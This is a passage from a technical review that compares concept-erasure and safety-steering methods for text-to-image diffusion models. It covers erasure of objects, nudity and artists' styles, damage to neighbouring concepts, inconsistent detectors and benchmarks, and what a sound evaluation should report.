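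AGE was less effective than MACE or UCE when the prompt used a synonym for an erased object, such as "trash truck". The object was still among the classifier's five best guesses in 38% of AGE's pictures, compared with 15% for MACE and 1% for UCE. Some of these pictures may show a closely related object that the classifier confuses with the erased one. But the erased object was the classifier's top guess in 21% of AGE's pictures and only 2% of MACE's, so confusion is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

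AGE also erased less reliably when it had to remove all 25 NetFive concepts at once. With a hand-made vocabulary, its erasure rate was 68.6%, and its preservation rate for 75 other concepts was 91.8%. ESD erased more (78.3%) but preserved less (72.1%), while UCE produced almost nothing recognizable. Buildings were especially hard to erase, and the classifier still found the erased ones in 74.8% of AGE's pictures.

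The candidate vocabulary had a large effect on erasure. With ImageNet's category names, AGE erased 93.5% and preserved 94.4% in one of the five-object runs. With 100 similar objects suggested by ChatGPT, it preserved 96.5% but erased only 41.8%. For "church", ChatGPT's suggestions included "chapel" and "shrine", which are too similar to a church to work as substitutes. The ImageNet vocabulary had an advantage because the classifier that scored the pictures uses the same categories.

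For nudity, the search passed through substitutes such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". On I2P, the detector found exposed body parts in 1.5% of AGE's pictures at its middle threshold, compared with 1.7% for AP and 2.4% for ESD. At the most sensitive threshold, AP did better than AGE (3.6% compared with 5.1%). AGE had the best FID (14.2, compared with 15.5 for AP).

AGE's advantage was less clear for artists' styles. It removed the excluded style more thoroughly than UCE did, with a CLIP score of 22.4 compared with 24.5, but changed other artists' pictures slightly more.

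### EraseBench: similar, related and paired concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, studied the same kind of damage with EraseBench, a set of more than 100 concepts that groups each erased concept with similar or related ones. After erasing "cat", for example, they prompted the model for tigers and cheetahs. They also included things that look different but often appear together, such as a lock and key.

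They tested five methods that change the model, including Receler, which adds small trained layers after each cross-attention layer. They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed what its prompt described. The first column of the table covers the erased objects, so its values should be low, and the other columns cover concepts that should remain.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
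|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Unrelated concepts hardly changed. For example, erasing "cat" had little or no effect on hot air balloons. This supports the NetFive result but extends the idea of a neighbour to concepts that don't look alike, such as a key and a lock. *GrOCE* (2025) similarly maps concepts by how often they occur together, as well as by similarity and hierarchy.

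UCE preserved other concepts best but erased the target concept least. Some of the damage it did was not visible in recognition scores. After UCE erased "cat", a human-feedback-based score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred the quality of the original model's pictures.

Explicitly protecting similar concepts helped only partly. When Amara and colleagues added tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve, pictures of these animals improved but still had flaws. Adding house, elephant and boat to the list did not help. As they protected a larger number of animals similar to cats, the erased cat concept increasingly reappeared in the images.

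The choice of substitute may explain some of the damage, because the team used an empty prompt wherever a method needed one. They also tried "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, but the results didn't consistently improve. Both are broad labels, so these trials don't test the closely related concepts that worked best as substitutes on NetFive.

### How many synonyms and prompts?

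The description of the excluded concept also matters. Chen and colleagues wrote the unsafe prompts for TRCE's edit of the cross-attention matrices by having GPT-4o list synonyms for sexual content and placing each synonym in several sentence templates. They varied the number of synonyms and measured the results of this editing stage alone. The first two result columns show how often prompts still produced nudity.

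| Synonyms | I2P | Evasive prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 57.4% | 10.90 | 30.99 |
| 5 | 14.6% | 30.9% | 11.17 | 30.87 |
| 10 | 10.9% | 21.7% | 11.58 | 30.75 |
| 20 | 5.1% | 9.8% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.5% | 12.74 | 30.06 |

Adding templates had a similar effect. Failures on I2P fell from 25.0% with one template to 5.1% with 15, then rose to 5.5% with 30. The team chose 20 synonyms and 15 templates, for a total of 300 prompts.

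Chen and colleagues conclude that a suitable number of synonyms improves both erasure and preservation, but their scores support only the claim about erasure, since FID worsened with every increase. Lower image quality is also the main evidence against using 50 synonyms. With 50, I2P failures rose by only about seven pictures out of 931, and evasive prompts succeeded less often than with 20.

Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases may reduce damage to similar concepts in some cases. When Amara and colleagues did this, pictures of similar concepts scored 78.3 for freedom from flaws, compared with 71.9 when they erased the concept alone and 71.4 when they erased it with unrelated concepts.

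TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, uses a mixture to describe the excluded concept, whereas AGE uses one for the substitute. At each training step, TICoE averages the embeddings of many prompts, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", using random positive weights that add up to 1. It combines this average with reference images.

Similarity to the concept's own embedding levels off above about 30 prompts, but the erasure results didn't change steadily with the number of prompts. For "gun", optimized evasive prompts succeeded 26% of the time with 10 prompts in the mixture, 12% with 20, 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. With the default setting, presumably about 30 prompts, they succeeded 2% of the time. These rates seem to come from only 50 test prompts, so the difference between the 20-prompt and 40-prompt mixtures may be just four pictures.

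The TICoE paper also tests other methods with the same set of prompts, which shows how a fuller description affects a neighbouring concept. The preserved concept in this test appears to be "camera", since TICoE's score matches its score for cameras elsewhere in the paper. The method SPM trains a small add-on to the model.

| Method | Evasive success: usual description | Shared prompts | Cameras preserved: usual description | Shared prompts |
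|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 20% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| UCE | 36% | 20% | 87.3% | 39.7% |
| FMN | 64% | 62% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| SPM | 60% | 44% | 86.4% | 63.5% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 8% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| TICoE | 2% | 2% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

For most of the other methods, the longer description made guns harder to recover, but it also made cameras harder to draw. UCE changed the most. TRCE, tested only with the shared prompts, had an evasive success rate of 32% and preserved 87.3% of cameras.

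Even with a good set of synonyms, a method can fail on some concepts. According to *ActErase* (2026), TRCE erased most objects well but failed on "church". ProtoRe, which steers without changing the weights, also failed mainly on churches.

### Which findings may apply to steering

Inference-time steering probably damages similar concepts too. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that training-free methods can weaken adjacent categories even when they act only on the part of the image that contains the excluded concept. But the damage may follow a different pattern, because steering doesn't alter weights that all concepts share. A safeguard with a threshold doesn't affect prompts that are far from the excluded concept, but negative guidance applied to every prompt can do wider damage, as it did to everyday objects in Jain and colleagues'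 test.

The choice of substitute matters only for steering methods that use one, such as SteerDiff with its word pairs and EBSG with the safe counterparts in its exemplar packs. Synonyms should also fail as substitutes in EBSG, because it pushes the image by the difference between the predictions for the substitute and the excluded concept. If those predictions are 0.42 and 0.46, the difference is 0.04. A near-synonym with a prediction of 0.45 reduces the difference to 0.01, making the push a quarter as strong.

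It is less clear that a close relative is also the best substitute in steering. On NetFive, it worked better because it did less damage to other concepts when the weights changed. In steering, it might instead help by keeping the picture closer to the user's request. *Differential Vector Erasure*, which steers FLUX without changing its weights, reverses the NetFive preference. It uses the parent category, or a clearly different member of the same category if there is no obvious parent. None of these studies includes the seven-way comparison on a steering method.

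The evidence for the asymmetry and for the fragility of poorly drawn concepts also comes only from fine-tuned models. The recommended numbers of synonyms and prompts have the same limitation, since TRCE and TICoE both change the model's weights. A longer list could have a similar drawback in SAFREE, but the best length for SAFREE may be very different from 20 synonyms or 30 prompts.

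## Whether the evaluations measure successful steering

Steering succeeds when a picture leaves out the excluded concept and still shows the rest of what the user asked for. Most published scores come from detectors that check only whether the concept is absent, so a safeguard can score well by ruining the picture. The scores also depend on the detector's settings and the choice of prompts.

### Ruined pictures that pass as safe

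A nudity detector checks for exposed body parts, so it flags nothing in an image of random noise. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which introduced EBSG, reports that Q16 and NudeNet frequently classify such noise as safe. It shows examples of images destroyed by strong guidance, but does not report how often the error occurs.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, from November 2026, shows how much a removal score can leave out. The study erased six concepts one at a time: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. It checked for each concept in 200 pictures and measured the CLIP score on 200 harmless captions. The table gives averages over the six concepts.

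| Model | Method | Concept absent | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SLD, maximum | 91.8% | 24.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SAeUron | 100% | 14.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 31.4% | 25.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | SLD, maximum | 93.4% | 24.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.83 |
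| Stable Diffusion 3 | ConceptPrune | 97.8% | 15.16 |

SAeUron and ConceptPrune would rank first on their respective models if only removal counted, but their CLIP scores show that their pictures barely matched the captions. The comparison doesn't establish whether a flaw in the methods or a poor choice of settings caused this. ConceptPrune kept a CLIP score of 25.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its score collapsed only on Stable Diffusion 3, to which the team running the comparison had adapted it.

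Averages across concepts can also hide damage from erasing one of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CeFlune, the study's own method, had a CLIP score above 25 after erasing five of the concepts individually, but only 19.58 after erasing parachutes.

### Four labels instead of two

Kil and colleagues, who developed EBSG, had a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-8B give each picture one of four labels. They wrote separate definitions for eight kinds of content, including these two:

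| Label | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | No human figure | No person, weapon, conflict or injury |
| Safe | A fully covered person | Relevant but harmless content, such as a peaceful protest |
| Partial | Swimwear, lingerie, or a bare chest with clothing below | An ambiguous hint, such as an unused weapon |
| Full | Clear and explicit nudity | A clear act of harm, a threat or a distressed victim |

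Only safe and partial pictures raise the safety rate, so a picture without relevant content counts against the safeguard. NudeNet and Q16 would normally count the same picture as a success.

The choice of measure changes how RECE, the method that edits attention weights, compares with SAFREE. On 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged 8.9% of the pictures from each method. Under the rubric, SAFREE had a safety rate of 83.5% and RECE had 54.4%. RECE produced no clear nudity, but 45.6% of its pictures contained no person.

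Kil and colleagues also ran Q16 on the pictures they had labelled for the six non-sexual categories of I2P. Each category has 60 prompts, and the table gives averages over all 360 pictures.

| Safeguard | Flagged by Q16 | Safety rate under the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 29.4% |
| RECE | 45.3% | 33.6% |
| SLD, maximum | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 31.4% | 52.2% |
| EBSG | 30.8% | 69.4% |
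| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 30.0% | 43.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.5% | 49.7% |

SLD halved the number of unsafe pictures according to Q16, but it produced only eight more acceptable pictures than the unprotected model according to the rubric. Ranking the safeguards by the rubric instead of Q16 moves EBSG from third place to first and Safety-Guided Flow from second to fourth. The four best Q16 scores are within four percentage points of each other, so Q16 hardly separates those safeguards.

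SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow does better than EBSG on nudity when measured with NudeNet, which flagged 1.4% of the first method's pictures on the UnlearnDiff prompts and 16.2% of EBSG's. Lost content does not explain the gap, because only 4.9% of the first method's pictures and 1.4% of EBSG's lacked a person. The "partial" label, which covers topless people, is a more likely reason. An operator who prohibits all nudity might reasonably prefer NudeNet's ranking.

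The "partial" label matters even more for self-harm. EBSG's safety rate there was 58.3%, which combines the 10.0% of pictures the judge labelled safe with the 48.3% it labelled partial. Partial content in this category includes a sad figure alone in the dark and a faint scar. Q16 flagged 55.0% of the same pictures.

The rubric also doesn't check whether a picture follows the prompt, which is part of successful steering. A clothed person in an office would count as safe even if the user had asked for a beach. The "not relevant" label covers both noise and coherent pictures of the wrong subject. Kil and colleagues inspected all the pictures with this label in a later EBSG experiment and found that every one was coherent but departed from the request.

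### How far to trust the judging model

In the first of two validations of Qwen3-VL-8B, Kil and colleagues gave it 672 pairs of pictures from MJ-Bench, a benchmark for automatic judges, and asked which one in each pair was safer. When it chose a picture, it was right 94.7% of the time. Counting ties as errors lowered its accuracy to 41.8%, so it must have declared a tie in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 100% and 35.3% on the same two measures.

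In the second test, twenty volunteers used the four labels to judge 400 pictures made without a safeguard, with SAFREE, or with EBSG. The model's label matched the human majority for 62.2% of the 328 pictures that received at least three votes. Agreement rose to 82.6% when "safe" and "partial" counted as one label, as they do in the safety rate. On this measure, agreement ranged from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content.

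| Model's label | Number of pictures | Human majority agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or partial | 164 | 160 |
| Full violation | 85 | 32 |
| Not relevant | 79 | 79 |

The model's "acceptable" and "irrelevant" labels are reliable, but it reports far too many full violations. It flagged 32 of the 34 violations that humans identified, plus 53 that they did not. Published violation rates based on this judge are therefore probably too high, and safety rates too low. This bias would not affect a ranking if it were the same for every safeguard, but the study does not show whether it is, because it reports agreement by category and label and not by safeguard. Kil and colleagues developed both the rubric and EBSG, so a test by another team would be stronger evidence for EBSG's lead.

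### The same safeguard in different papers

Scores can differ widely even between studies that use the same model and prompt set. The next table compares results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P.

| Study | What counts as unsafe | No safeguard | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Flag from Q16 or NudeNet, ten images per prompt | 39% | 9% |
| SteerDiff paper | Flag from Q16 or NudeNet, three images per prompt | 30.17% | 5.15% |
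| Cai and colleagues | Flag from Q16 | 35.6% | 22.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flag from Q16 or a nudity classifier, 3,270 prompts | 33.6% | – |
| Kil and colleagues | Full violation, 60 prompts per category | 63.1% | 22.4% |

The 22.6% for SLD is the average of Cai and colleagues' category rates, because their printed overall rate is wrong. The unprotected model's scores are fairly close in the first four rows, but SLD's vary more than fourfold. In the hate category, SLD scored 3.9% in the SteerDiff paper and 41.1% in Cai and colleagues' table, a tenfold difference. The 41.1% is almost twice the unprotected model's rate, which suggests another error.

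Results on evasive prompts vary even more. These are success rates for Ring-A-Bell prompts aimed at nudity, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Study | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | 71.3% | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79.7% | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| Kil and colleagues, NudeNet | 63.3% | 49.4% | 8.9% |
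| Na and colleagues | 92% | 24% | 64% |

SAFREE appears much safer than SLD in four of the studies and much less safe in the fifth, so published results could be used to justify choosing either.

SLD's settings account for part of the variation in its reported rates. In the original SLD paper, changing the setting from weak to maximum lowered the I2P rate from 29% to 9%. The SteerDiff paper used the maximum setting and reported 5.15%. The 22.6% in Cai and colleagues' table falls between the original weak and medium results, so it may come from a weaker setting.

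The studies also used different rules for detecting nudity. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as sexual content. The brain-localization study counted any exposed body part that NudeNet detected with a score above 0.45, including feet, bellies, armpits and male chests. Kil and colleagues required a score of 0.8. A picture of a barefoot man could therefore count as nudity in the brain-localization study but as safe under Schramowski and colleagues' rule. The brain-localization study's broad definition may help explain why SLD's maximum setting removed nudity from only 58% of its pictures but every other concept from at least 96%.

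The number of images per prompt matters when a study counts prompts instead of images. If each image has a probability q of being unsafe and a prompt fails when any of its n images is unsafe, the failure rate is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a prompt counts as flagged when any of its images is flagged, generating more images raises the share of flagged prompts. When each image independently has a 30% chance of being flagged, that share is 30% with one image per prompt, 51% with two and 66% with three. Images from the same prompt tend to be alike, so the real increase is smaller. Zhang and colleagues use this rule with two images per prompt in T2I-RiskyPrompt, so the benchmark's results are not comparable with a share of flagged images.

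Prompt selection can matter more than any of these. Kil and colleagues chose I2P prompts with high Q16 scores, which helps explain why their unprotected model did so badly. Harder Ring-A-Bell prompts may likewise explain SAFREE's poor result in Na and colleagues' test.

Scores vary partly by chance, so a lead of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence. Over three runs on Ring-A-Bell, the standard deviation of the safety rate was 4.8 percentage points for SLD and 2.0 for EBSG. The brain-localization study kept only prompts that had produced the concept in all five trial images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet in the main test the same model failed to produce a recognizable tench 32% of the time.

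Picture-quality scores are just as hard to compare across papers. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP score of 25.75 in the brain-localization study and 31.38 in *Decoupled Safety Control*, so a score of 25 would be a small loss in the first and a serious one in the second. SAFREE's FID is 8.96 in Kil and colleagues' test and 36.35 in Yoon and colleagues', although both compare its pictures with the unprotected model's.

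Teams sometimes disagree about whether a method works at all. Kil and colleagues found that SDD, a fine-tuning method, changed harmless pictures less than any other safeguard they tested, with an FID of 4.73. But in *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025), SDD lost about two thirds of its CLIP score on ordinary captions. Fuchi and Takagi reimplemented the methods and erased different concepts, so the drop may be due to their version of SDD.

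### What newer benchmarks add

T2I-RiskyPrompt has 14 subcategories, including separate ones for weapons, blood, logos, and cartoon characters. Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts, used a language model to make them clearer, and removed near-duplicates. They generated four pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and kept only the prompts that produced the intended content.

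The results for the finer categories show gaps in the detectors. Q16 recognized 94.8% of terrifying pictures and 88.5% of bloody ones, but only 10.5% of explicit pornography and 0.2% of logos. Its average over the 14 subcategories was 47.9%. A low Q16 score for sexual or copyrighted content may therefore mean that Q16 missed the content.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by telling the detector what to look for. They annotated the risky elements in the pictures from each prompt and asked a small vision-language model whether a new picture contained them. The model's average accuracy was 91.8%, up from 71.0% when it had only general definitions of each category. These figures cover only risky pictures, so they don't show how often the model would flag a harmless one. The method could also miss a picture that is risky in a way the annotators had not seen.

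No safeguard was best in every category. TRCE did well on pornography and copyrighted characters, while MACE and SafetyDPO, another fine-tuning method, did better on more varied harmful content. SPEED, which edits the weights by formula, did well on political figures. Kil and colleagues found that results also varied by brand. SLD's strong setting succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for BMW but only 21.4% for Coca-Cola. EBSG averaged 98.3% over four brands, and UCE averaged 92.9%.

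Fuchi and Takagi's benchmark, EraseEval, combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

M = (M₁ · M₂ · M₃ · M₄)^¼

M₁ compares descriptions of the pictures that the original and edited models produce when the prompt names the excluded concept. M₂ compares the pictures themselves when the prompt only implies the concept. Both scores are zero for a picture that still shows the concept. M₃ and M₄ measure how well the edited model preserves the original's caption match and image quality, respectively, on harmless captions. M is the geometric mean of the four scores, which keeps a good result on one measure from hiding a bad one on another. For artists' styles, UCE scored 0.962, 0.333, 0.999 and 0.984 on M₁ through M₄. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.82, but M is 0.75.

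Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ten of the methods kept at least 96% of the original CLIP score in every group of concepts, so this common measure barely distinguishes them. It detects a collapse like SAeUron's but misses subtler damage. M₂ distinguished the methods much better, with scores from 0.18 to 0.58 for artists' styles. Erased styles often returned when the prompt only hinted at them. For instance, after the SPM method erased Van Gogh's style, a prompt for a painting of a starry night brought it back.

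M₁ compares written descriptions, which seems too lenient a test to detect a badly damaged picture. SDD scored about 0.94 on it for every group of concepts, even though its pictures from ordinary captions had collapsed. Methods that left the model intact scored about the same on styles, at 0.93 to 0.98.

Tests on closely related concepts, like those in EraseBench, reveal damage that tests on general captions don't. The brain-localization study excluded Van Gogh's style, then requested images of five everyday objects and images in the styles of five other artists. The last two columns show how often the requested style or object was missing, so lower is better.

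| Method | Van Gogh's style absent | Other artists' styles missing | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| UCE | 43.5% | 12.8% | 1.1% |
| CeFlune | 100% | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| ESD | 90.0% | 37.0% | 0.7% |
| SLD, maximum | 97.0% | 40.2% | 1.7% |
| SAeUron | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |

SLD hardly affected everyday objects but lost two fifths of the other artists' styles. This is direct evidence that inference-time steering can damage neighbouring concepts, as fine-tuning does.

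### Audits of what a model retains

A model may still be able to draw an excluded concept even when the concept is missing from its pictures. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 13 concepts to test six methods that edit Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added a signal from the original model to the edited model's internal activations and checked whether the concept returned more often than with a random signal.

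The concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations of method and concept that Shi and colleagues could test. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted concepts returned in only 14 of 39. They call the results exploratory because they had seen some test results when they made choices about the method.

A new test with fixed settings gave a weaker result. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the signal and none of 48 with a random signal. That difference of 15 percentage points is below the 20 points required in the main test. Human judges saw a cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the signal and 1 of 20 with a random signal. On FLUX.1-schnell, the detector found an erased dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the signal and 8 of 48 with a random signal.

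These recoveries don't prove that the edited model retained the concept, because the signal carries information from the original. The detector also sometimes counted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat, as the concept. Detectors can therefore exaggerate a safeguard's failures as well as its successes.

Inference-time steering leaves the concept in the model by design, so evaluations should test whether the safeguard holds while it is running. Kil and colleagues disturbed EBSG's sampling with extra noise and made 24 attempts for each of 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. Even when they chose the attempt that NudeNet rated most unsafe for each prompt, only one prompt produced clear nudity. The test does not cover a user who has the weights and switches EBSG off.

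### What a sound evaluation should report

Evaluations should report each suppression score with the unprotected model's score on the same prompts, the safeguard's settings, the detector's labels and threshold, and the number of images per prompt. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the images generated with each safeguard, because a detector may be stricter with some safeguards' images than with others. Reporting partial and full violations separately would let operators apply their own policies.

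Evaluators need to check whether images generated from risky prompts still match the acceptable parts of those prompts. Studies usually measure safety on risky prompts and picture quality on harmless captions, so neither score measures this. If someone asks for a nude woman on a sunny beach, an evaluator could check whether the image still shows a woman, a beach and sunshine.

Evaluations need a separate test for damage to neighbouring concepts, using prompts for similar artists, objects or characters. Operators with long blacklists also need to know how well a method excludes many concepts at once. CeFlune removed five concepts 96.2% of the time when it erased them separately, but 83.9% when it erased them together.

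A study that tests evasive prompts should name the exact version of each prompt set and report success rates for several sets, because the rates can differ widely between them. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, 27.8% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against SAFREE, compared with 60.1% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

The evaluation should include a current model. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky content for 79.0% of prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 for 92.3%. Part of that increase comes from selecting prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3, but newer models are also better at drawing complicated scenes and legible logos. The rate rose from 74.1% to 98.7% for drug-crime prompts but fell from 97.6% to 83.4% for explicit pornography. A safeguard tested only for nudity on the older model may therefore face a different problem on a newer one. *InGuard* reports tests on FLUX.2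 and Qwen-Image-2512, which are closer to what an operator would use today.
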